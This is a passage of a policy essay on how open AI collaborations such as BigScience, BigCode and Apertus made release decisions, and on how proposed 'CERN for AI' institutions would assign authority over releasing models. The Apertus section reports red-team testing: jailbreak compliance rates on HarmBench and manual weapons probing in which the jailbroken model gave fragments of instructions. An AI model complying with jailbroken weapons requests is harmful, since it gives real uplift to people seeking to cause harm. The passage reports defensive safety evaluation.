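Most of these checks concern money and work, not whether a project might harm people who never joined it. The Resources Review Board asks whether a collaboration spent its money properly, and LIGO's panel asks whether a group did its work. Even the elected politicians who challenged ITER and the Super Collider worried mainly about cost and management.

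ITER's response to the 2013 review shows how easily a consortium can put its own reputation first. The council let only its members and a few senior managers read the full report. Iotti explained that people unfamiliar with the ITER agreement might have taken the project for a major failure. Taxpayers in the member countries learned of the findings because The New Yorker published a leaked summary.

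On safety, however, ITER is more accountable to outsiders than CERN is. It must satisfy the French nuclear safety authority, whose budget doesn't depend on ITER or on the project's scientific success. Becoulet's list of causes suggests that the authority could delay the project. This oversight gives people living near the reactor a better reason to trust it than any promise from its builders.

Outsiders still need to watch how the regulator uses its power. ITER (2026) welcomed the authority's agreement to exempt the vacuum vessel, the first barrier against a release of radioactive material, from French rules on pressure equipment. The exemption will save the project time and money. It may be sound, since lawmakers did not write those rules with fusion reactors in mind and ITER says it will maintain the same quality. But because ITER benefits, the public has to rely on the authority's reasons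 rather than the council's approval.

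## How have joint AI projects made release decisions so far?

BigScience, an open collaboration that ran from January 2021 until the summer of 2022, was the first large attempt to build an AI model through the kind of collaboration physicists use to build a detector. Its organisers were inspired by projects such as the Human Genome Project and the search for gravitational waves, according to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022). They copied the working groups and the long author lists. But while a physics collaboration decides whether to publish after it has seen a result, BigScience and the main projects that followed it planned, before training their models, to publish them.

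### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience began with talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online, and the French public bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer. At the time, companies trained most large language models in private. BigScience set out to train one of similar size in the open, and its organisers recruited lawyers, linguists and philosophers as well as engineers. More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions to the published work from 365 of them.

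The volunteers formed 30 working groups and produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Its training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). The final training run took about three and a half months on 384 specialised chips, and the project published the weights in early July 2022.

BigScience's founders had in effect decided at the start to release the model. Le Scao and colleagues describe the project as a collaboration "whose goal was the public release of an LLM", and the application for computing time had named openness as one of the project's values. By the time participants could test the finished model, they were mainly settling the terms of its release, such as what the licence should forbid.

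Hugging Face's chief scientific officer held final authority over BigScience, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), so the company would have had the last word if anyone had wanted to reopen the release decision. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on the project full-time.

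### Consensus with a deadline

Working groups were supposed to make everyday decisions by consensus, which meant addressing the concerns of everyone who was affected or had relevant expertise before moving on. Their chairs held a call every two weeks, and members argued mostly in writing because they lived on several continents.

Unlike the managers of ATLAS, BigScience's members could not put off hard choices, because they had the supercomputer only for a fixed period. They should have agreed on how to govern the data before choosing the sources, but they did much of both at once. When consensus came too slowly for a deadline, Hugging Face's staff often solved the problem themselves. Akiki and colleagues, three of whom worked at Hugging Face, doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help.

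A developer from EleutherAI, a non-profit that also builds open models, told Linåker and colleagues that committees are "very inefficient ways to reach consensus", and that guiding dozens of people takes compromise instead of agreement.

BigScience therefore had a stronger centre than its structure suggests. An ATLAS institute can bargain because it builds part of the detector, whereas a BigScience volunteer could withhold only some unpaid work, which the sponsor's employees could often do instead. This made the model easier to finish, but it would have left a volunteer who opposed the release with very little leverage.

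### A charter and a licence

Participants also wrote an ethical charter, a moral commitment to shared values such as inclusivity and responsibility. They adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which included people who had no time for long discussions of ethics but gave participants less chance to argue over individual points. The charter influenced the project's choices about data and was one of the sources for BLOOM's licence.

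BLOOM's licence lets anyone use the model free of charge, provided they avoid 13 listed kinds of use. Le Scao and colleagues say it is meant to balance unrestricted access with responsible use. The restrictions also cover models made by altering BLOOM or by training on its outputs.

Enforcing the licence is much harder, because someone has to discover a breach on a computer that the project can't monitor, have the legal right to act on it, and be willing to pay for a lawsuit. BigScience never became a legal entity, had no money of its own for a lawsuit, and had largely ended its organised work before the release. Both accounts of the project date from 2022, too early to show whether anyone would enforce the licence.

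Hugging Face could presumably remove an offending version from its website, but not the copies people had already downloaded. The licence is still useful with a hospital or company whose lawyers read the terms, but it offers little protection against a criminal, so it can't replace a decision about whether the model is safe to publish.

### What the participants would change

After the project ended, its organisers surveyed the participants. Only 24 answered, about 2% of those who had registered, and they were probably more enthusiastic than the rest. They rated the collaboration highly, and almost 70% said they would join a follow-up. But they disliked the poor communication between working groups and the difficulty of joining late. Most asked for more steering, a chance to join earlier, and more funding in a future project.

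The organisers were most unsure whether BigScience should have become a legal entity. They kept it informal because founding an organisation would have taken too long. Informality let researchers from industry take part without seeking approval from several layers of management, but it also put off companies with cautious legal departments and meant that the project could not hire staff or pay contributors. The organisers recommend that similar projects appoint full-time programme managers early.

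These lessons concern how to finish a model, and the organisers may well have struck the right balance for that purpose. The lack of a legal entity matters more for a release decision, because BigScience could not itself have signed a binding promise to keep weights private until a review was complete, or been sued for breaking one. The ATLAS memorandum is not legally binding either, but ATLAS works at a laboratory that is a legal entity and can refuse to run an experiment.

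### BigCode's governance card

BigCode, announced in September 2022, kept the open membership but put two companies formally in charge, Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. They signed a research agreement to develop models that write computer code. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), the project had 675 participants by May 2023, who settled most technical questions in working groups and smaller task forces. If they could not agree, the group's leader tried to help, and a steering committee broke the tie as a last resort. One person from each company led the committee, and its original core team came entirely from the two companies.

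This arrangement was clearer than BigScience's because any participant could find out who would settle a dispute. But it was no more independent, since the companies had supplied the chips and up to half of the labour, and both had told the public to expect a model.

The card covers consent in the most detail. BigCode trained its models on The Stack, a collection of code from the code-hosting site GitHub. It used only code whose licence allowed free reuse, and built a tool that let programmers check whether their code was included and ask for its removal. By the time the project prepared the data for StarCoder, its main model, 44 people had opted out.

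That number could mean that few programmers objected. Project members also held interviews and workshops with about 50 people. Most felt neutral or positive about this use of their code, and nobody interviewed wanted to opt out. But people can object only if they know the dataset exists. Some of those who did opt out said that BigCode should have asked permission first, or that it was unfair to use their work without paying them.

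The order of events also weakened the right to object. BigCode published The Stack on 27 October 2022 and introduced the opt-out on 15 November, so for almost three weeks anyone could download code whose owners had no formal way to remove it. The terms of use require people to switch to the newest version of the dataset, but somebody has to check that they do. Removing one person's code from a trained model remains an unsolved problem, so an opt-out needs to come before training, just as a safety review needs to come before the release of weights.

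BigCode was more careful with private information. It paid 1,399 people to mark names, passwords and similar details in 12,000 samples of code, then used the results to train a program that masked such details in StarCoder's training data. Researchers must apply for access to the marked samples, and the project decides case by case. BigCode could evidently restrict access when it thought full openness would harm someone.

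BigCode released StarCoder in May 2023 to anyone who accepted a licence similar to BLOOM's. The licence forbids specified uses, and anyone who passes the model on must impose similar restrictions and keep its documentation. A licence for an earlier BigCode model gives malware as an example of a forbidden use. Hughes and colleagues list help with malware among the risks of such models, but their card describes no test of how much StarCoder could help. The card also has no rule on who may stop a release or which results would require stopping one. The steering committee could presumably have refused to release the model, but a programmer worried about malware would have had to guess that it had this power.

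*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the paper on the next version, still presents the card as an example for later projects. The card handles data and internal disputes well, but a project with a more dangerous model would need to add the missing rule.

### Fourteen projects compared

Linåker and colleagues looked for wider patterns. They began with 250 much-downloaded models on Hugging Face's website, selected 14 projects from different regions and kinds of organisation, and interviewed 17 of their developers. They found five ways of running a project:

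| Type of project | Examples | Who usually has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company |
| One research institute | SEA-LION in Singapore, OLMo in the United States | The institute, with some influence from partners and donors |
| Several institutes | OpenGPT-X in Germany | The partners, under a joint agreement |
| Volunteers backed by a non-profit | EleutherAI's Pythia, Poland's Bielik | A core group at or close to the non-profit |
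| Volunteers backed by a company | BigScience | Often the company |

Of these projects, OpenGPT-X is the closest to a consortium. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, led ten organisations, including universities and companies. The idea dated from 2021, when two of its researchers applied for a grant to build an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. The grant agreement gave each partner a defined job. The technical university in Dresden, for example, evaluated the models and managed the copies of them saved during training.

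This arrangement could support a credible release decision, because one partner tests what others have built, and a signed agreement can require the partners to act on its findings. But a partner whose job is to measure performance cannot delay a release unless the others give it that power. Linåker and colleagues report that the partners exercised authority through such agreements, but not whether any clause dealt with a dangerous model.

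The interviews also showed that developers worked with a few selected partners during training, and that most collaboration came after release, when anyone could test or adapt the model. Open projects therefore get most of their outside scrutiny after they can no longer take the weights back. Some projects gave partners early access, as AI Singapore did with SEA-LION, but mainly to collect feedback on how well the models worked.

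Linåker and colleagues call it striking that safety was "largely absent" from their findings. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem, because they asked about collaboration, motives and governance, and developers who tested their models carefully may have had no reason to mention it. The sample also began with popular models that people could already download. That list would have left out any project that kept its model private, so the study can't show how often projects decide against release.

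Two other joint efforts face the same problem of dividing authority. OpenEuroLLM, started in 2025, brings together about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres to build open language models. The Trillion Parameter Consortium, started in 2023, is a looser network of laboratories, universities and companies interested in very large models for science. Partners in such groups answer to different employers and funders, so any power to hold back a model would need to be in an agreement they had all accepted, preferably before any of them had a copy.

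### How Apertus tested its model

The Swiss model Apertus has a more detailed public record of safety testing. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, using public computing power, and released it in September 2025. It has two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The project published the weights, the training code, the intermediate copies of the model and the means to reconstruct the training data.

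Users could remove any safety training, so the developers filtered toxic and personal material out of the training data and did not try to make the model resist "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. They left that to whoever built a product with the model.

The results on standard tests were mixed. On HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, the larger Apertus model complied 32% of the time, compared with 39% for a Llama model of the same size and 11% for a similar model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Apertus complied with 10% of plain requests, but with 36% when testers used human-written jailbreaks.

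The developers also tested by hand for dangers that such benchmarks might miss. For chemical, biological and other weapons, they jailbroke Apertus first, which was the right approach because a malicious user could do the same. The model produced fragments of instructions with worrying ingredients, but nothing complete or specific enough to be more useful than sources people could quickly find elsewhere. The developers then described procedures that experts recognise as ways to make improvised weapons, and asked the model what would result. It gave general safety warnings but never identified any of the procedures as potentially useful for making a weapon.

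Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported finding no issue that "would have warranted the delay of the model release". They evidently considered delay an option, while the BigCode card does not show that BigCode did. But when they describe the tests, they don't say who could have ordered a delay or what result would have required one. The project's own members, who wanted to publish, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders have to trust their judgment.

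The developers of Apertus based their release decision partly on a comparison with what was already available. Apertus was less reliable on medical misinformation in less widely used languages, but they decided that this should not block the release, partly because it did much better than other open-weight models. There is a good argument for this approach, since withholding a model protects nobody if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last one, each model can pass the comparison while the total danger keeps growing. A risk threshold fixed in advance would prevent this.

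The project also wrote a Swiss AI Charter, with 11 articles on how its models should behave. Under one article, a model should presume against irreversible actions when values conflict. The developers applied this principle to the model's answers, but publishing the weights was itself irreversible, and the charter has no procedure for deciding whether to publish them.

Outsiders can inspect how the Swiss team prepared the data for Apertus and trained the model, a kind of access that OPERA's critics lacked. They could do so only after the release, so their findings could improve the next version but not undo the first release.

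The Swiss AI Initiative has since released Apertus 1.5, which can reason through problems, follow instructions better and accept more than text as input. The results of the 2025 weapons tests depended heavily on gaps in the first model's knowledge, so they may not apply to the new version.

### CERN and Mistral

On 15 October 2026, CERN and Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models, signed a statement of intent to develop AI for science together. They plan a "Large Physics Model" trained on billions of simulated proton collisions. It would take over tasks, such as identifying particles, that physicists now divide among many specialised programs, and might also flag unexpected signals. They disclosed no timeline or budget, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026).

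The announcement contains no rule on who would own the weights, who could stop their release or who would review the model's safety. The omission is not alarming for now, because a statement of intent is an early step and a model that reconstructs particle collisions would be of little use to a malicious user. CERN's chief information officer said that the partners wanted capabilities that the whole physics community could share, in keeping with CERN's duty to publish its results.

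CERN and Mistral also both said that their models could later serve other sciences. A model for chemistry or biology might be much more dangerous to share, so a release rule that suited the physics model might not suit it. The partners could avoid this problem by agreeing, before CERN hands over its data and expertise, that each extension to a new field needs its own release decision.

### How far were these models from the frontier?

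BLOOM was large for a public project, but it was not a frontier model. It had almost the same number of parameters as GPT-3, which OpenAI announced two years earlier. In April 2022, three months before BLOOM's release, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters.

A rule of thumb gives a better comparison. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. BLOOM trained on 366 billion tokens:

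6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, which works out to about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than six times as many as BLOOM. BLOOM's abilities were also modest. Le Scao and colleagues found that its average score on several English tests of reasoning and comprehension was close to random guessing, as were the scores of most similar models.

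StarCoder matched an early OpenAI coding model, as its developers had intended, but by then OpenAI had released GPT-4, which was far stronger. Apertus took about 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, 17 times as many as BLOOM but only two-thirds of the 10<sup>25</sup> above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. On multilingual tests, its developers reported nearly the best results among fully open models, a group that excludes the leading companies' systems. A year later, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported more than four million downloads and some practical uses, but also weaknesses on key tasks that still limited the model's ability to compete.

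These releases were easier to defend because the models were behind the frontier. Stronger models were already in use, and other developers had published open models of similar ability, so releasing one more probably added little danger. The projects also had good reasons to publish, including better coverage of neglected languages and more material for independent research.

For the same reason, their record is poor evidence of how a joint project would handle a dangerous model. Apertus passed one of its weapons tests because it failed to recognise instructions that an expert would have recognised at once. A frontier model might well recognise them and explain how to improve them. Its developers would then have to decide whether to withhold the model and disappoint funders and volunteers who had joined on the promise of an open release, a promise similar to the genome centres' commitment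 to share data under the Bermuda Principles. None of the published accounts of BLOOM, StarCoder and Apertus describes a project that had to make that choice.

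## Do the proposals for a "CERN for AI" settle who decides?

BigScience and the projects that followed it could publish their models at little risk because stronger ones were already in use. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to pay for models at or near the frontier, some of which might be too dangerous to publish. Their proposals need a rule on who may approve, delay or forbid a release, but most lack one.

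The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), which was written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and proposes a European institution. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argues for a company modelled on the European aircraft maker. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", mid-sized countries that have good researchers and some computing power but can't keep up with the United States and China on their own. Belfield proposes that the United States lead a project with its allies and the large AI companies.

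| Proposal | Members | Money | Who decides on a release | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU states and close partners, including the UK, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years, mostly public | Member governments, by a weighted supermajority | Open weights, licensed weights or hosted access, depending on the danger |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Bridge powers, not listed by name | Members' contributions of money, chips, data or staff | Left to the founders, with no voting rule | Left to the founders; licensing assumed |
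| Tan and colleagues | Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and several European countries | Public investment, guaranteed purchases and sales | No rule for the whole group | A shared hosted service, plus each country's own version |
| Belfield | The United States and its allies | Governments and companies, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars | The US government, after consulting the others | Hosted access, or weights for licensed bodies |

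### Governments vote and experts advise

Petropoulos and colleagues propose a Member Representative Board with one political representative from each member state. States that invested more would have more votes. Major decisions would need a supermajority, and the founders would negotiate the threshold. The board would approve significant decisions about scaling up and distributing models, and could replace the executive director, who would run the institution from day to day.

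Two boards of experts would advise the governments. The Scaling and Deployment Board, whose members would not answer to the executive director, would help write a safety framework, audit whether staff followed it, and make recommendations on releases. The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the institution kept to its purpose and would publish part of its findings.

This design is promising because competent people outside the management would examine a model, and the safety framework would set risk thresholds before anyone knew the test results. But it is unclear whether the experts on the Scaling and Deployment Board could stop a release they objected to. Petropoulos and colleagues call the board's recommendations advisory, but also write that the governments would approve decisions the board had proposed. If the governments could only approve releases that the board proposed, the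 experts could block one by not proposing it, but if the board only advises, the governments could release a model over its objections.

The governments would also have a stake in the outcome. Companies would help fund the institution in exchange for a licence to use its models, and member countries might share any surplus.

The supermajority helps guard against a hasty release. But if withdrawing a model also counted as a major decision, a minority of states could keep a dangerous one in use.

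Petropoulos and colleagues would have the institution publish the weights of its safer models, license those of riskier ones to approved firms, and keep the most dangerous models on its own computers. But the institution's managers, rather than the governments, would make some of the most important choices earlier. After a three-month trial period, they would place each research programme in a lower or an upper security tier. Lower-tier programmes would usually work through partner laboratories across Europe, while upper-tier teams would nearly always work in-house with very little outside collaboration. If the managers put a programme in the wrong tier, dozens of people might have copies of a dangerous model before any government had voted.

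Petropoulos and colleagues expect their rules to become outdated, so they suggest a Responsible Governance Plan naming events that would trigger stronger oversight. For example, the institution might add another check on releases once its models passed a certain level of ability. Planning these changes in advance is better than inventing new rules in an emergency. In one passage, though, they say that both the governments and the executive director would have to approve the plan, which would let the director veto limits on their own power.

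### Leaving the decision for later

Abecassis and colleagues spend most of their blueprint on why bridge powers should cooperate and whether they could afford to. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. By a projection they admit is rough, the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the computers from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. They recommend "agile and streamlined" governance, in which member states oversee managers who are free to run operations, but they propose no voting rule.

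An endnote leaves release to the founding members, who would decide whether to license the partnership's models, run them centrally, publish them openly or combine these options. Leaving this open is understandable in a short document meant to interest governments with different views. But if the founders postponed the decision until they had a model, each would negotiate already knowing what it stood to gain.

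In another endnote, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership would spread technology more widely than a single state would, because members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold it from everyone. They count this as a benefit, and it probably is when the model is safe, but the same disagreement could prevent the partnership from keeping a dangerous model's weights private.

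Holger Hoos, a computer scientist at RWTH Aachen University and one of the blueprint's 29 authors, has campaigned for a European "CERN for AI" since 2018. He does so through CAIRNE, a network of European AI laboratories that he co-founded under the name CLAIRE. The network's original plan was to connect existing research centres to one large public facility, with computing power on the scale of a big technology company, where visiting scientists could work together. This plan resembles CERN more closely than the other proposals do, since researchers would share an expensive machine and keep their jobs at home. Its supporters have focused more on getting the facility built and on human-centred, openly shared research than on who could veto the release of a dangerous model. That was reasonable in 2018, when the best language models could barely write a coherent page, but a facility that trained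 frontier models would also need a veto rule.

Tan and colleagues propose a more commercial organisation, a Public AI Company. They doubt that research consortia can make products people will use, and liken a typical European project with twenty partners to twenty separate research agendas. The company would start with a few national laboratories or firms, such as France's Mistral or Japan's RIKEN, which would share the expensive first stage of training. Each would then adapt the model to its country's language and culture and run it in local data centres. Tan and colleagues leave the legal structure open, suggesting anything from a merger to a cooperative, and want managers to base commercial decisions on customers' needs instead of political favour.

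The plan's main text includes no safety review before release, and the division of labour would make one difficult to add later because every national organisation would own a version of the model. If engineers in Spain found a serious danger, they could withdraw the Spanish version, but the plan gives them no way to stop the Japanese one. The partners would therefore need to decide jointly on release before the shared model left the site where they trained it.

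The advice to start with four laboratories instead of twenty is still sensible. A small group would find it easier to agree on a release rule, and later members could accept that rule as a condition of joining.

### One government decides

Belfield gives the clearest answer, which is that the US government would decide. Its allies and the companies would have the right to hear about decisions and give their views. He considers three other ways to make decisions: consensus, one vote per state, and votes that depend partly on money, as at the International Monetary Fund. He thinks each would risk deadlock or let the other members outvote the United States, which Washington would be unlikely to accept.

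He compares this to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, which the United States led and in which each ally's level of access depended on its contribution. The computers would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. Users in member countries would send requests to a central model, or the project would transfer the weights to licensed bodies that inspectors could monitor, much as they monitor uranium fuel at power stations.

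Allies could still influence the project by threatening to leave, though the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, suggests that threat may have little effect. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists but had no say in decisions, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. An ally that wanted more influence over an AI project would have to secure it before contributing money, researchers and chips.

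As the single decision-maker, the US government could act quickly and could certainly stop a release. But it would also gain the most from the project, so outsiders would have little reason to expect it to judge the risks impartially. Belfield partly addresses this by suggesting that an international agency could oversee the project, the transfer of weights and the licensed bodies. His plan would be more credible if that agency could also refuse a release.

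### What the European Union has set up

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024. According to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, the Commission is now trying to keep that promise through RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. RAISE, launched in November 2025, links existing facilities across Europe instead of building a central laboratory, and its core is a €107 million series of grant calls. It was still in its pilot phase at the end of August 2026, when the Commission was recruiting scientists for an academic advisory board (ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026)).

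RAISE may well help biologists and climate scientists use AI, but its budget is far too small to train a frontier model. It is less than half a percent of what Petropoulos and colleagues think their institution would need in its first three years.

A second initiative, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), is closer to the proposals. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December 2026, as Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced. It will combine public computing power and private investment in a new research laboratory. The laboratory will be a non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the initial funding is over €1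 billion and the laboratory is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027.

The private commitments average €160 million a year. Abecassis and colleagues expect a single leading training run to cost about $2.8 billion in 2027, so EFAI will probably need public computing time, cheaper methods or much more money to reach the frontier.

EFAI appears to have grown out of a plan by France, Germany and the Commission that the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* welcomed. The organisers meant to launch in early 2026 and to hand over promising projects once "private capital can take over". If EFAI also hands over projects, its founders will have to decide what happens to a model when its project leaves the laboratory. A company that took the weights might not be bound by any promise the laboratory had made about releasing them.

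MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists the laboratory's early research priorities, which include AI agents that carry out tasks on their own and AI for machines such as robots. Such systems could do harm in ways that a program for sorting particle collisions could not. The laboratory has not opened yet, so its founders can still settle or improve their rules for releasing models before they have built one.

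Large data centres known as AI gigafactories are supposed to supply much of Europe's computing power. The EU created a legal framework for them in early 2026 and invited bids that summer. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the Commission expects each one to cost at least €4–5 billion and wants a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". That model makes them a poor substitute for CERN as a host laboratory. CERN's Research Board can refuse an experiment that the physicists want, but a commercial data centre earns money by renting out its machines, so it would have a reason to accept a risky customer.

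### Would a joint project make the race worse?

A serious objection to all these plans is that several organisations are already racing to build stronger AI, and adding another would not slow them down. Existing developers might hurry to stay ahead of it. More people would also learn how to build dangerous models, and thieves would have another set of weights to steal. On this view, governments should first agree on verifiable limits for every developer, and only then consider building something together.

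The supporters' aims give the objection some weight. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to "track or even surpass the AI frontier", and they list stronger military capabilities among its benefits. Tan and colleagues want a product that can compete with ChatGPT. Belfield warns that a project run by one country might lead others to race, and a rival could see a bloc of allied countries the same way.

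Verified limits would probably rely on computer chips, which are easier to count than ideas. Belfield describes a system in which governments would give each advanced chip a unique identity and keep a register of owners. Developers would report large training runs in advance, with an assessment of their risks. Auditors could then send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, without needing to see what the chips were computing. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for a secret training run. Countries that refused to take part would lose the right to import the most advanced chips.

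Supporters can reply that such a system might take years or decades to build, as Belfield admits, while companies keep releasing models. He also concedes that the system would matter much less if developers found ways to train strong models with fewer chips or to spread training over many distant sites. Countries without a frontier project may also have little influence on the negotiations. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a successful partnership would give its members bargaining power over global rules. They also argue that it could attract researchers who dislike corporate secrecy, which would press companies to behave more responsibly.

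The Centre for Future Generations adds that a non-profit could escape the pressure on companies to "release or perish". This is a good argument for public money, but it assumes governments would be more patient than investors, and a minister who had spent billions to catch up with American companies might not be.

Belfield replies instead that a joint project could reduce the number of competitors. If a pilot went well, governments would gradually bring private and national projects into it, until it carried out most of the largest training runs. A single project with a clear lead could spend more time on safety. But it would begin as one more competitor, and would help only if the others agreed to join. It would also exclude China, since Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

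The objection is strongest against a project whose main purpose is to catch up, and weaker against one that merges existing developers or studies safety without trying to build the most capable model. Supporters could also answer it better by accepting limits themselves. A consortium could let outside auditors monitor its chips and could report its training runs before any treaty required this, to show that verification is practical. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could connect data centres in different countries to train one model, but Belfield warns that this would be harder to monitor than a single site.

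### How far does the comparison with physics hold?

Belfield doubts that CERN is the right template. CERN, ITER and the International Space Station are mainly scientific projects with few military uses, so rival states can share them, whereas a frontier model is a strategic asset. This is a good reason not to copy CERN's membership, but some of physicists' working practices might still be useful.

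LIGO's practice of showing every draft to every member would work less well when the research has commercial value. Physicists compete for credit, which all of a paper's authors receive when it appears, but companies compete for customers. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading AI laboratories rely on trade secrets more than on patents to avoid revealing their methods. A company might therefore refuse to let a competitor's engineers examine how it had trained a model, even within a consortium. Review by rivals can still work in a smaller group, as it did on the panel that assessed the LHC's restart. Companies could nominate a few reviewers under strict confidentiality rules. The annual check on spending at the LHC experiments would also still work, because it doesn't require anyone to reveal a trade secret.

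The risk of theft is a bigger obstacle to open review. Belfield uses a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. When he wrote in 2024, no AI company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Only the top two levels protect against hostile states. To reach them, a developer might have to investigate its employees' finances and relationships, ban personal phones, make people work in windowless rooms and exclude some nationalities. CERN's scientists come from more than 100 countries, and a secure AI laboratory could hardly be that open. Secret tests like LIGO's blind injections would still be possible, and might even be easier to run among people already used to keeping secrets.

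Secrecy also creates a problem that physicists have mostly avoided. Belfield argues that secrecy contributed to several panics during the Cold War, such as the American fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, because few people could question the evidence. He recommends protection for whistleblowers and oversight by legislators and courts. An AI consortium that can't show its evidence to a thousand members would need these safeguards more than LIGO does.

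When a release is irreversible, a consortium can't rely on outsiders to help find a mistake after publication, as OPERA did. Petropoulos and colleagues' plan reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because testers might underestimate a model's danger before the institution publishes the weights. The consortium could still follow CERN's practice of raising the collider's energy in steps for as long as it hosted the model itself.

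Long reviews are a disadvantage when rivals move fast. LIGO and Virgo spent six months checking the fake signal, and no competitor could have announced the discovery first. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by three months to more than six. After a LIGO-style review, a consortium might find that someone else had already published a model with the same abilities. The ATLAS managers' habit of postponing hard decisions would be even less suitable. But LIGO also has shorter procedures that an AI project could borrow, such as one-week comment periods and a named person who must settle disputes. A consortium could give its reviewers a deadline, provided that a model stayed private if they needed longer.

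Physicists also had an advantage because the feared danger came from the collider, which CERN could have switched off. AI developers worry mainly about the model they produce, so a host laboratory's control over the machines would give much less protection. A safety report written before the project began, like CERN's in 2008, would also become outdated as users found new ways to use the model.

Still, the apparatus poses risks in AI too, because a model can leak or behave dangerously during training and testing. A version of CERN's approval procedure would therefore be useful, with experts examining a proposed training run before the host provided the machines. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually require every frontier developer to obtain such approval. CERN's practice of having outside scientists report on safety to a body that can stop the project would work as well for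 a model as for a collider. For the risks of the product itself, the late review of the bird flu papers is a closer precedent than anything at CERN.

### When a government overrules the developer

In all the proposals, a project's members or managers decide on releases, but a government might not leave that decision to them. In June 2026 a US presidential order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any requirement for a licence. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it had already released. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions About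 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

The Commerce Department had the power to make binding decisions, which most expert boards lack. It could use that power because Anthropic hosted its models and could switch them off.

Such an order has a harder time passing the other tests of a credible decision. A developer that relied on a voluntary framework could not have known which results would lead to a compulsory withdrawal. A government may want to protect its military or commercial advantage as well as public safety. When a government withdraws a model and allows it back 19 days later, outsiders need to know what the government found and what changed before they can judge either decision.

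A consortium spread over several countries would be in a more complicated position than Anthropic. Suppose it ran a model in Germany for members in Canada, France and Japan, with help from an American company, and the US government ordered the model's withdrawal. The American company would have to obey, and might take its engineers and software with it. The other members could argue that the order did not apply to them. But Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier project would, in practice, need American-designed chips, and that their plan depends on continued access to them. The United States could block the sale of the consortium's next generation of computers.

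The other countries would have some means of resisting. Belfield points out that the Netherlands makes essential equipment for chip factories and Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips that American companies design. Both could in theory withhold supplies in return. He doubts they would, because the United States' Asian allies depend on it for their defence. A consortium of bridge powers might therefore obey an American order that none of its members had voted for.

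How the order worked would depend on which proposal the founders had followed:

- In Belfield's project, the US government would already be the decision-maker, so it could withdraw a hosted model from every member at once. Allies that had built hospital or military systems around the model would lose them too.
- In the institution that Petropoulos and colleagues describe, the governments on the board would have to choose between complying and risking their supply of chips. If they needed a supermajority to withdraw a model, a minority could delay the answer for weeks.
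- In the company that Tan and colleagues propose, each national organisation would probably follow its own government. Some versions of the model would disappear while others stayed in use.

The legal form of a consortium would give it only limited protection. Petropoulos and colleagues favour a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private body under EU law, and a treaty might add immunity like CERN's from Swiss courts. Neither would require an American company to keep selling chips. Agreements between the members might also fail if their governments fell out, as happened to Russian institutes at CERN.

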